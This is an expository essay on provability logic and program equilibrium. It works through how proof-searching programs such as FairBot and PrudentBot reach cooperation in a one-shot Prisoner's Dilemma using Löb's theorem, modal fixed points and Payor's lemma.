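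This is why formulas without letters are easy to decide. Kudinov and Rybakov (2025) confirm in *Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)* that the time required grows only polynomially with the formula's length. With letters, the problem is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most such problems have no known fast method. Pakhomov (2013) notes in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* that a single letter is enough to make GL this hard. Kudinov and Rybakov list S5 as coNP-complete, which is probably easier.

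### Sentences that refer to themselves

A program's action may depend on what is provable about that same action, so we need to solve equations such as p ↔ ¬□p. In 1975, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that a large class of these equations have solutions in GL. If every p in a formula A(p) is inside a box, then there is a formula H, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves H ↔ A(H). H is called the fixed point of A(p), and it is unique in the sense that GL proves any two solutions equivalent.

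We can use the chain to find the fixed point of ¬□p. At world 0, □p is true, so p must be false. World 1 sees only world 0, where p is false, so □p is false and p is true. Every later world also sees world 0, so p is true at all of them. In the table, ¬□⊥ has these same values. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA. For Henkin's equation p ↔ □p, the same method makes p true at world 0 and then at every later world, so the solution is ⊤.

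The chain also shows why there is exactly one solution. The value of a boxed formula at a world depends only on worlds further down, so we can fill in the values from the bottom up and never have a choice. This argument wouldn't work if p could appear outside a box. For example, every sentence is a solution to p ↔ p, and p ↔ ¬p has no solution.

An equation may also contain letters other than p. The solution of p ↔ □(p → q) is □q, because □q implies □(□q → q) by distribution, and the converse is Löb's axiom. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, cousin_it (2017) reads p as an action and q as an outcome, so that the action happens if and only if it provably leads to the outcome. The action happens if q is ⊤, but not if q is ⊥, because the solution is then □⊥, which is false.

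To solve several equations at once, one solves the first, substitutes the solution into the others, and repeats. *A primer on provability logic* adds that the solutions are unique among all sentences of arithmetic, including those that GL can't express. If PA proves that two programs' actions satisfy the equations, their actions are the solution that GL gives, no matter how the programs are written.

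Suppose FairBot plays against a contrary program that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Let f mean that FairBot cooperates and c mean that the contrary program cooperates. The equations are f ↔ □c and c ↔ ¬□f.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | true | false | false | false |
| c | false | false | true | true |

So FairBot defects and the contrary program cooperates. Arbital's *Modal combat* works through the same pair of formulas and correctly concludes that f is false. It also finds a correct formula for c, equivalent to ¬□□⊥, but wrongly calls that formula false.

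### Knowledge and provability compared

S5 and GL have different laws for their boxes. In the table below, O means K_i in the middle column and □ in the last.

| Law | Knowledge (S5) | Provability (GL) |
|---|---|---|
| O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | yes | yes |
| If p is a theorem, so is Op | yes | yes |
| Op → OOp | yes | yes |
| Op → p | yes | only if p is itself a theorem |
| ¬Op → O¬Op | yes | no |
| O(Op → p) → Op | no | yes |

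The first two laws make S5 players logically omniscient. They are unobjectionable for □, because □p requires only that a proof of p exist, however long, even if nobody has found it.

The fifth law would mean that whenever PA doesn't prove a sentence p, PA can prove that it doesn't prove p. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out when p is ⊥.

The most important difference is that knowledge satisfies Op → p, while provability satisfies Löb's axiom, O(Op → p) → Op. In S5, players also know that whatever they know is true, so K_i(K_i p → p) holds for every p. If knowledge also satisfied Löb's axiom, K_i p would follow for every p, and players would know everything, including falsehoods. So no consistent logic can have both laws for the same operator. We may believe that everything PA proves is true, but PA can't prove this in general.

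Neither of the two notions is a weaker version of the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that comparing their strength, or combining them in one system, seems misguided. We can still ask the same question about both logics and compare the answers.

### Two players who wait for each other

Let a mean that Row cooperates and b that Column cooperates. Suppose each player cooperates if and only if they know that the other does:

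a ↔ K_Row b and b ↔ K_Column a.

Suppose also that these rules are common knowledge, and so true at every world. Knowledge implies truth, so if either player cooperates, the other does too. This leaves two outcomes, and S5 allows both. In a model with a single world where a and b are true, each player knows that the other cooperates, so both cooperate, as the rules require. In a model with a single world where a and b are false, neither player knows that the other cooperates, because it isn't true, so both defect, which also satisfies the rules. A model can contain both worlds, as long as both players can tell them apart.

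Now suppose that each player cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other does:

a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a.

At world 0, every boxed formula is true, so a and b are both true. World 1 sees only world 0, so □a and □b are true at world 1, and therefore a and b are too. The same reasoning applies at every later world. The only solution is for a and b both to be equivalent to ⊤, so PA proves that both players cooperate.

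In S5, every world is accessible from itself, so whether Row cooperates at a world depends on whether Column cooperates at that same world, and vice versa. We can consistently assume either that both cooperate or that both defect. In GL, whether a player cooperates at a world depends only on the worlds below it. Everything is provable at the lowest world, so both players cooperate there. They also cooperate at each higher world, because they cooperate at all the worlds below it.

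The fixed points that Jäger describes also show the difference. The knowledge equations together imply a ↔ K_Row K_Column a. If we start with all worlds and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, we keep all of them. This is the greatest fixed point, where the players always cooperate. If we start with no worlds, we never get any. This is the least fixed point, where they never cooperate. With □□ in place of the knowledge operators, starting with all the worlds on the chain again keeps them all. But starting with none gives worlds 0 and 1 after one application, worlds 0 to 3 after two, and eventually every world. The least and greatest fixed points are therefore the same, so there is only one fixed point.

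Dropping the law that knowledge is true would still leave both outcomes possible. The resulting logic of belief allows worlds that are accessible from themselves, because people can have beliefs that happen to be true, whereas Löb's axiom excludes such worlds.

Mutual defection, which also seemed to fit FairBot's definition, does make both equations true if PA is sound. But the uniqueness theorem requires PA to *prove* the equations; their truth isn't enough. *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) states the theorem with this condition, requiring the equation to be both true and provable.

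For example, let a and b both be the sentence 0 = 1. The equation 0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1) is true, but PA can't prove it, because proving it would amount to proving PA's own consistency. When a and b describe the actions of two programs, PA can prove the equations, because it can verify from each program's text when that program cooperates. If PA is consistent, it can't prove equations of this form for any two sentences that it refutes.

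## How do two programs that search for proofs come to cooperate?

When two FairBots play each other, their actions satisfy a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, so both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes online as cousin_it, described a program of this kind in 2010 and was the first to prove that it cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues published his proof with his permission. They also designed a program that earns more than FairBot against some opponents, and asked whether any program of this type is best.

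### Two FairBots

Suppose both players submit FairBot's text, and let p mean that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. PA can verify from the text that FairBot cooperates whenever its opponent provably cooperates, so PA proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p.

Now suppose that two people write FairBots separately, in different programming languages. Let a mean that Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's, and b that Column's cooperates with Row's. Each of these lines is a theorem of PA:

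1. □b → a and □a → b, from the texts of the two programs.
2. (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b), from line 1.
3. □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b), because a proof of "a and b" yields a proof of each.
4. □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), from lines 2 and 3.
5. a ∧ b, by Löb's theorem from line 4.

Line 1 uses only half of FairBot's definition, that it cooperates *if* it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The argument therefore works for any two programs that follow this rule, whatever they do when they find no such proof.

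The two FairBots can search for proofs in different theories. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one uses PA+1 and the other uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. These theories contradict each other, but both contain everything that PA proves, so a PA proof of cooperation is enough for both programs to cooperate. Using the false axiom is still a bad idea, because that FairBot would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and such a program in fact defects.

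Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but it can't be used in the same way to show that they defect. For that, PA would have to prove that if there is a proof of the opponent's defection, FairBot defects. But FairBot defects only if there is no proof of the opponent's cooperation. If PA were inconsistent, it would contain proofs of both, and PA can't rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency.

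FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it can't be exploited as long as PA is sound. Levine assumes only that PA is right about the outputs of the programs in question. If the opponent halts, PA only needs to be consistent. When such an opponent defects, PA can prove this by tracing its run, and a consistent theory can't also prove that the opponent cooperates.

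A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. If Column submits FairBot, Row can never defect while Column cooperates, so Row can't get more than 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this equilibrium for general Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, and Duclaux and colleagues confirm it for FairBots with a sufficiently large length limit.

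### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which earns it 2 when defecting would earn 3. A program can't avoid this loss by defecting against every program that provably cooperates with it, because it would then lose FairBot's cooperation too. An earlier candidate called Masquerade had this problem with FairBot. Barasz and colleagues found nothing better, according to the announcement of their paper, until two of them had written software that works out the results of such matches.

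The program they found, PrudentBot, distinguishes CooperateBot from FairBot by how each treats DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, and FairBot doesn't. PrudentBot's definition is:

PrudentBot(X) = C if and only if □(X(PrudentBot) = C) and □(¬□⊥ → X(DefectBot) = D).

PrudentBot checks whether PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and whether PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

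We can work out its matches on the chain of worlds, where □A is true at a world if A is true at every lower world. Each row shows the action of the program in the first column.

| Program | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
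| PrudentBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |

The last column shows what the program actually does. FairBot and PrudentBot have a C at world 0 against DefectBot because they would cooperate with anyone if PA were inconsistent. For both programs, cooperating with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥.

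When PrudentBot plays FairBot, the DefectBot check becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is always true, so only the cooperation check remains. Each program then cooperates if and only if the other provably does, which gives the same equations as two FairBots. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot unless PA is inconsistent, so the same calculation applies when it plays itself.

CooperateBot always passes PrudentBot's cooperation check. But it cooperates with DefectBot, so the DefectBot check becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. This is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false at all later worlds. So PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. Neither PA nor PA+1 can prove that it defects, but PA+2, which adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, can.

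### Why PrudentBot needs a second theory

Suppose we make both checks in PA. The modified program's definition is:

V(X) = C if and only if □(X(V) = C) and □(X(DefectBot) = D).

Against DefectBot, V still cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. A problem arises when V plays itself, because PA must then prove that V defects against DefectBot. This amounts to proving ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Since □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, the check succeeds only at world 0.

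| Program | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| V | V | C | D | D | D |
| V | FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot | V | C | C | D | D |

V defects against itself and against FairBot, which also defects against V. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so PrudentBot's DefectBot check succeeds immediately.

Barasz and colleagues point out that PrudentBot would cooperate with more opponents if it used PA+n with a large n for the DefectBot check, and would be no easier to exploit, because the cooperation check stays the same. In an online discussion of the paper, someone asked whether PrudentBots cooperate if their theories differ in strength. They do if each one's DefectBot check uses a theory that proves the consistency of the theory in the other's cooperation check. The standard PrudentBot, which uses PA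 for the cooperation check and PA+1 for the DefectBot check, therefore fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+100 cooperates with the standard one and with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot both belong to a family that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A program X is a modal agent if its action against any opponent Z follows a fixed formula φ of provability logic:

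X(Z) = C if and only if φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Inside φ, the letter Z(X) stands for "Z cooperates with X", and the other letters stand for Z's cooperation with other modal agents Y₁ to Yₙ. Every letter must be inside a box, so X can respond only to what is provable about Z's actions. PA must prove the equivalence for every Z.

A modal agent has rank 0 if its formula mentions only how Z treats X. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0, with the formulas ⊤, ⊥ and □Z(X). The formula of a higher-rank program may also mention how Z treats other programs, as long as they have lower rank. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula mentions how Z treats DefectBot. This rule prevents two programs from each being defined by how the opponent treats the other. Rank is different from the number of nested boxes, although Arbital's article equates them at one point. For example, a program that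 cooperates if and only if □□Z(X) has two nested boxes but rank 0.

The outcome of a match between modal agents depends only on their formulas, not on the programming language or the method of coding texts as numbers. To find it, we first solve any matches against lower-rank programs, as we did with FairBot against DefectBot. We then substitute the results into the two formulas and solve the remaining pair of equations. The solution is unique because every letter is inside a box, and PA proves that the programs' actions agree with it. LaVictoire and colleagues add that for any two of the programs they define, some theory PA+n settles how the two programs play each other.

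A formula may also mention X's own action, because the fixed-point theorem can eliminate that reference. Consider a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that both players will choose the same action. With p for its own cooperation and q for its opponent's, the equation is p ↔ □(p ↔ q). At each world, p is true as long as q was true at every earlier world. At the first world where q is false, p is still true, so the two differ there, and p is false at every later world. The equation p ↔ □q gives p the same values, so this program is equivalent to FairBot. According to *Is there only one FairBot?*, the condition that Slepnev originally used is also equivalent to FairBot's.

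A modal agent's action also doesn't depend on how its opponent's program is written, as long as the opponent's behaviour is the same. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if PA proves, for every opponent, that they take the same action against it. The only facts about Z that enter φ are its actions against X and against Y₁ to Yₙ. Replacing Z with a behaviourally equivalent program replaces each of these facts with a provably equivalent one, so X's action stays the same.

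CliqueBot fails this test, so it is not a modal agent. Suppose a second program also cooperates only with opponents whose text is exactly CliqueBot's, but has an extra comment in its own text. The two programs act the same against every opponent, but CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against the second program.

Every box is true at world 0, so a modal agent takes the same action there against everyone. As a participant in the online discussion observed, PA therefore can't prove both that a modal agent cooperates with one opponent and that it defects against another. V cooperates only with programs that PA proves cooperate with V and defect against DefectBot, so it fails to cooperate with any modal agent.

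### Why PrudentBot refers to DefectBot

PrudentBot checks how its opponent would play against another agent. A modal agent needs some check of this kind to provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a rank-0 modal agent, which has no such check, provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Let φ be X's formula, and suppose PA proves X(FairBot), meaning that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA proves each of the following:

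1. X(CooperateBot) ↔ φ(⊤), because CooperateBot always cooperates.
2. X(FairBot) ↔ φ(□X(FairBot)), because FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □X(FairBot).
3. □X(FairBot), by necessitation from the assumption.
4. φ(□X(FairBot)) ↔ φ(⊤), because line 3 makes □X(FairBot) equivalent to ⊤.
5. X(CooperateBot), from lines 1, 2 and 4 and the assumption.

X's action depends only on how its opponent treats X, and a FairBot that provably cooperates with X treats it the same way CooperateBot does. Assuming that X's cooperation is provable loses little generality, because FairBot cooperates with X only if it has found a proof that X cooperates.

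Several people have nevertheless proposed rank-0 rivals to PrudentBot. One proposal from the online discussion is to defect if PA proves a contradiction, and otherwise to cooperate if and only if PA proves that both players will choose the same action. Its formula is ¬□⊥ ∧ □(p ↔ q). This differs from FairBot in disguise only by the extra clause, but the clause changes how it plays:

| Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | From then on |
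|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | D | C | C | C |
| CooperateBot | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot | D | D | D | D |

The rival is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and exploits CooperateBot. As the theorem requires, it and FairBot defect against each other. Its proponent wasn't sure that this counts against it. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everybody, and the rational response would be to defect, as the rival does. Because PA can't rule out its own inconsistency, FairBot defects against the rival. On this view, FairBot unfairly defects against programs that take a sensible precaution. A defender of PrudentBot admitted relying on intuition for the claim that a good decision theory should achieve cooperation with FairBot.

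*Yet More Modal Combat* objects to the DefectBot check. If the players are physical computers, an opponent that found DefectBot in place of PrudentBot might consider investigating this anomaly more important than the game. The post proposes a program that uses a weak theory W and a stronger theory S. The program defects if W proves that the opponent cooperates. Otherwise, it cooperates if and only if S proves that the opponent cooperates. If W is PA and S is PA+1, this program cooperates with itself and defects against CooperateBot.

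A reader pointed out that this program and a FairBot that uses PA defect against each other. If W is PA, the program can't cooperate with any FairBot that uses a sound theory. If such a FairBot cooperated, it would have found a proof that the program cooperates. PA could check that proof and so prove that FairBot cooperates. The program would then defect, so FairBot's sound theory would have proved something false, which is impossible. Another reader doubted the original objection, because PrudentBot doesn't impersonate DefectBot and only checks what the opponent does in a different match.

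The theorem also leads to a further question. *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every rank-0 modal agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. A reply to the post shows that this is true if the agent's formula has no nested boxes. Such a formula combines □q, □¬q and □⊥, and only four combinations are unexploitable: ⊥, □⊥, □q ∧ ¬□⊥, and □q. Of these, only □q, which is FairBot, cooperates with itself.

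The claim is false with nested boxes. A program that cooperates if and only if □□q is unexploitable if PA is sound, and it cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot doesn't treat it the way it treats FairBot. The program cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □□⊥ is true, i.e. if PA+1 is inconsistent. To pass PrudentBot's DefectBot check, the program would therefore need PA+1 to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So PrudentBot defects against the program, although the two could safely cooperate. They would cooperate if the DefectBot check used PA+2.

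### Is there a best modal agent?

No program does as well as possible against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. That opponent isn't a modal agent, but the same problem arises when all the players are modal agents. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

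TrollBot shows how arbitrary such treatment can be. It cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot. The best reply to DefectBot is to defect, but any program that does so gets at most 1 against TrollBot, so no program can get the best available payoff against both DefectBot and TrollBot.

UnfairBot, suggested in the online discussion, leads to a similar conflict. It cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X defects against it. DefectBot gets UnfairBot to cooperate, and CooperateBot gets FairBot to cooperate, but no modal agent can do both. PA would have to prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot, which is impossible because the agent takes the same action against both at world 0.

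Modal agents can't always respond well to what an opponent does, even if we set aside opponents like TrollBot, which nobody trying to win would submit. JustBot, for example, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. The best reply is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, for a payoff of 3. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text achieves this. No modal agent can, because JustBot and FairBot take the same action against every opponent, and modal agents can't treat such behaviourally equivalent programs differently.

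WaitFairBot exploits a limit on how far ahead a modal agent can look. For each number K there is a version with this definition:

WaitFairBot_K(X) = C if and only if ¬□^(K+1)⊥ and □(¬□^K⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K) = C).

The first condition is false at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects there. From world K+1 on, it acts like a FairBot that uses PA+K and cooperates if X has cooperated at every earlier world from K on.

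Any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough. Suppose X defects against DefectBot from world n on, and let K be at least n. X's action at world K depends only on what its opponent does at lower worlds, where WaitFairBot_K defects, as DefectBot does. So X defects at world K. This makes the second condition false at every later world, so WaitFairBot_K never cooperates. A FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) would have achieved mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K, but it fails against versions with a larger K.

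Cooperating with opponents whose actions are hard to prove would reward programs for being obscure and then defecting. A participant in the online discussion worried that defecting against such opponents amounts to defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter. The reply was that a sophisticated program can still act on simple proofs when it finds them, and so remain predictable to simpler opponents. On this view, the policy is to defect against opponents that won't let you work out how they will respond to you, whether or not they are smarter.

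Barasz and colleagues list finding a meaningful standard of optimality as an open problem, and don't claim to have ruled one out. They suggest that PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. They also suggest that programs with conditions about all other programs might avoid some of these obstacles, though proofs about such programs would be harder.

### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

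PrudentBot is better than FairBot only if it is good to defect against CooperateBot. Some people see this defection as a flaw, since CooperateBot has done nothing to deserve it. Barasz and colleagues think people react this way because they imagine CooperateBot as a person. They describe someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause a larger outbreak, but it very probably won't. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating. The paper's announcement makes the same point with the example of making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on you.

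They add that the virus might be worth negotiating with if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutated accordingly. They also note that if you cared about the virus's welfare as much as your friends' health, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This answers much of the moral objection, because a player who would be sorry to see CooperateBot get 0 should include that in the payoffs.

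There are also strategic objections. One participant in the online discussion described a series of programs called pseudo tit-for-tat. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level runs its opponent against the program one level down and copies what the opponent does. Exploiting level 0 therefore has consequences at level 1, as these payoffs show:

| Program | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
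|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Defects only against level 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot then defects against level 1, so level 2 defects against PrudentBot, and so on. Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains 1 point for every CooperateBot it meets and loses 1 for every higher-level program. One participant in the discussion replied that CooperateBots are more common, because anything that acts without predicting you can count as one. Another generalised the example to any opponent that treats you as you treat some third program, and said that how common such opponents are relative to those third programs is an empirical question. That seems right, and provability logic can't answer it.

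An evolutionary argument favors PrudentBot over FairBot. Suppose programs reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and a fraction e of the population are CooperateBots while the rest are FairBots. Everyone gets 2 from everyone, so nothing stops e from drifting upward. A lone DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, for an average of 1 + 2e. Once more than half the population are CooperateBots, DefectBots do better than the rest and spread. But in a population of PrudentBots, a CooperateBot gets 0 from everyone and dies out.

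The participant who raised this problem thought that PrudentBot only postpones it. PrudentBots and FairBots get 2 from each other, so FairBots can gradually replace PrudentBots, and after that nothing keeps CooperateBots out. The participant preferred CliqueBots, which immediately punish any mutant. But CliqueBots are stable because they cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, the limitation that FairBot was designed to overcome.

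### Real players and other games

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". The programs exchange their texts with perfect reliability, and even versions with length limits might need impractically long computations. People's ability to read each other only slightly resembles this exchange. Governments and corporations may be closer, but Barasz and colleagues don't think the results apply straightforwardly to them either. They claim only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

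The Prisoner's Dilemma is also an unusually easy game for these programs, because mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for. Suppose Row and Column can each choose A, B or neither. If both choose A, Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed. Otherwise both get 0. Row might submit a program that chooses A if it proves that its opponent chooses A, and otherwise chooses neither. If Column submits the same program, Löb's theorem again leads both to choose A. But if Column submits the corresponding program for B, neither program finds a proof, and both players get 0. The players still have to settle on A or B when they choose their programs. Barasz and colleagues observe that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem of this sort, and they leave open how to resolve it.

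In games where one player's win is the other's loss, modal agents may have no equilibrium. Suppose Row wins if two coins match and Column wins if they don't. In ordinary play, this game has an equilibrium in which each coin is equally likely to show either side. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers a game in which, for any finite set of modal agents on one side, some modal agent on the other side beats them all. A modal agent's action stops changing at some world in the chain, so an opponent that looks further along can respond to that final action.

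Letting players choose a modal agent at random doesn't produce an equilibrium. There are only as many modal agents as whole numbers, so any random choice puts at least 99% of its probability on some finite set of them. The other player can beat every agent in that set, and so win at least 99% of the time. The same argument works for any percentage below 100, so in an equilibrium each player would have to win with probability 1, which is impossible because they can't both win.

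## Can cooperation be proved without Löb's theorem?

The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses Löb's theorem, and the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Andrew Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that one could avoid this sentence by making the entire proof refer to itself. In 2023 Critch published a different shortcut, based on a lemma by James Payor, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. The lemma has a six-line proof and suggests a version of FairBot whose reasoning looks more like a choice, but this version is equivalent to FairBot in provability logic.

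### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma is that if □(□p → p) → p is a theorem, then p is a theorem. Given that assumption, each of these lines is a theorem:

1. p → (□p → p), a tautology.
2. □p → □(□p → p), by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
3. □(□p → p) → p. This is the assumption.
4. □p → p, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□p → p), by necessitation from line 4.
6. p, from lines 5 and 3.

| | Löb's theorem | Payor's lemma |
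|---|---|---|
| Assumed theorem | □p → p | □(□p → p) → p |
| Conclusion | p | p |
| Proof uses necessitation and distribution | yes | yes |
| Proof uses □p → □□p | yes | no |
| Proof uses a self-referential sentence | yes | no |
| Also true of knowledge in S5 | no | yes |

Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so Löb's theorem can be used wherever Payor's lemma can. In PA the converse also holds. If PA proves □p → p, then Payor's assumption follows by Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p. The two results therefore apply to the same sentences of arithmetic. Payor's lemma is easier to prove because it assumes more.

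Necessitation, distribution and □p → □□p aren't enough to prove Löb's theorem, because all three hold in S5, where □p → p is a theorem even when p is false. Payor's lemma does hold in S5, but only trivially, because □(□p → p) is always true there, so assuming that it implies p amounts to assuming p. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, including S5 and GL.

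### Supposing that you cooperate

Let a mean that Row's program cooperates and b that Column's does. FairBot's rule is a ↔ □b. Payor's lemma suggests this rule instead:

a ↔ □(□a → b).

Row's program now looks for a proof that if its own cooperation is provable, then Column's program cooperates. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, calls this program the Payorian FairBot.

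Payor was motivated by dissatisfaction with proofs that use Löb's theorem. He wanted agents to work out how their actions affect their opponent, see that mutual cooperation is possible, and choose it for that reason, and he thought the Löbian proof was a poor model of this. The theorem does apply to bad outcomes as well as good ones. If a program defects whenever it finds a proof that it will defect, Löb's theorem implies that it defects. A reader of *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, a post from November 2025, called it "harmful fatalism" to bring about a bad outcome because you believe it will happen.

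Payor says he found his rule by thinking through how a player would model an opponent. Row tries to predict Column and notices that Column is checking whether Row provably cooperates. Since Row controls the answer, Row can suppose that it is yes and see what Column does, rather than keep tracing how each player predicts the other.

The arrow in □a → b is a weak substitute for "would lead to", because the implication is true whenever □a is false. So if Row's program could prove that its own cooperation has no proof, it would cooperate with anyone, which worried some readers of Critch's post. Payor replied that this can't happen. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a special case of Löb's theorem, implies that PA can't prove of any sentence that it lacks a proof.

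### How deep the argument goes

The March 2026 post uses Kripke models to show that two Payorian FairBots cooperate. Column's rule is b ↔ □(□b → a). PA proves both players' rules, so they hold at every world. Suppose a is false at some world w0.

- Row's condition □(□a → b) must be false at w0. So w0 sees a world w1 where □a is true and b is false.
- Since b is false at w1, Column's condition □(□b → a) is false there too. So w1 sees a world w2 where □b is true and a is false.
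- But □a is true at w1, so a must be true at w2, which is a contradiction.

So a is true at every world, and b is too, by the same argument. The contradiction comes one step earlier against CooperateBot, because b can't be false at w1.

The post interprets w1 as Row's simulation of Column, assuming that Row provably cooperates, and w2 as the simulated Column's simulation of Row. The assumption still applies at w2, which stops the regress. The post's author thinks people reason this way: "I imagine you imagining me, and we're done." For the original FairBot, the author had to add the self-referential sentence by hand and didn't reach a contradiction until four worlds deep. *How to read tableaux*, by the same author, shows that longer proof as a tree diagram, mainly to demonstrate how unwieldy it is.

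However, the Löbian argument doesn't have to go that deep. Let p mean that FairBot cooperates with its copy, so p ↔ □p, and let s be the sentence from the proof of Löb's theorem, so s ↔ (□s → p).

No world can have □s true and p false. At such a world □p would be false, so p would be false at some second world accessible from it. Since □s is true at the first world, s would be true at the second, and so would □s, by the law □s → □□s. But s and □s together imply p, which contradicts p being false at the second world.

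Now suppose p is false at w0. Then □s is false at w0, so w0 sees a world w1 where s is false. Then □s is true and p is false at w1, which we have just ruled out by looking one world further, at w2. So this argument also goes only two worlds deep. The difference is that it needs s and the law □p → □□p, while Payor's needs neither.

One can avoid s because GL allows no endless chain of worlds in which each sees the next. If p were false at w0, it would also be false at some world that w0 sees, then at some world that one sees, and so on forever, so p must be true at w0. The March post expresses a preference against settling a match by saying that it would otherwise lead to an infinite discussion.

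### The same program after all

In Payor's rule, a ↔ □(□a → b), the a on the right is inside a box, so the equation has only one solution in GL, whatever b is. That solution is □b, because substituting it for a gives □b ↔ □(□□b → b), which is provable in GL.

- From left to right, b implies □□b → b, so □b implies □(□□b → b) by necessitation and distribution.
- From right to left, □b implies □□b, so □□b → b implies □b → b. Hence □(□□b → b) implies □(□b → b), and Löb's axiom gives □b.

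So PA proves a ↔ □b, which is FairBot's rule. *Is there only one FairBot?* outlines this argument. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* has a July 2026 follow-up by the same author that concedes the point in its title, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. The two programs act the same against every opponent, so Payor's rule scores no better or worse than FairBot's.

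Payor's other constructions for two players don't escape this either. He published them in 2023, shortly after Critch's post. In the simplest, Column is an ordinary FairBot, with b ↔ □a, and Row tries to prove a → b:

a ↔ □(a → b).

Row's cooperation (a) is equivalent to a boxed sentence, so a implies □a. By Column's rule, □a implies Column's cooperation (b). PA can prove all this, so Row cooperates and Column does too. Payor saw a flaw in this construction, because it requires Column to know that Row never cooperates for reasons Column can't verify.

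Payor therefore replaced a → b with □a → b. Column's rule guarantees □a → b, so Row's condition is met immediately. He called this the cleanest construction he knew for two agents. He also described a version in which a separate mechanism x, with x ↔ □(□x → b), makes the decision, and Row cooperates when x is activated. Column then has to understand only x, not the rest of Row's program.

In GL, □b is the solution to all three equations. Payor noted in a comment on his own post that the core mechanism resembles Löb's theorem. He had hoped to cover cases that the theorem doesn't, and said he was now confused about whether he had.

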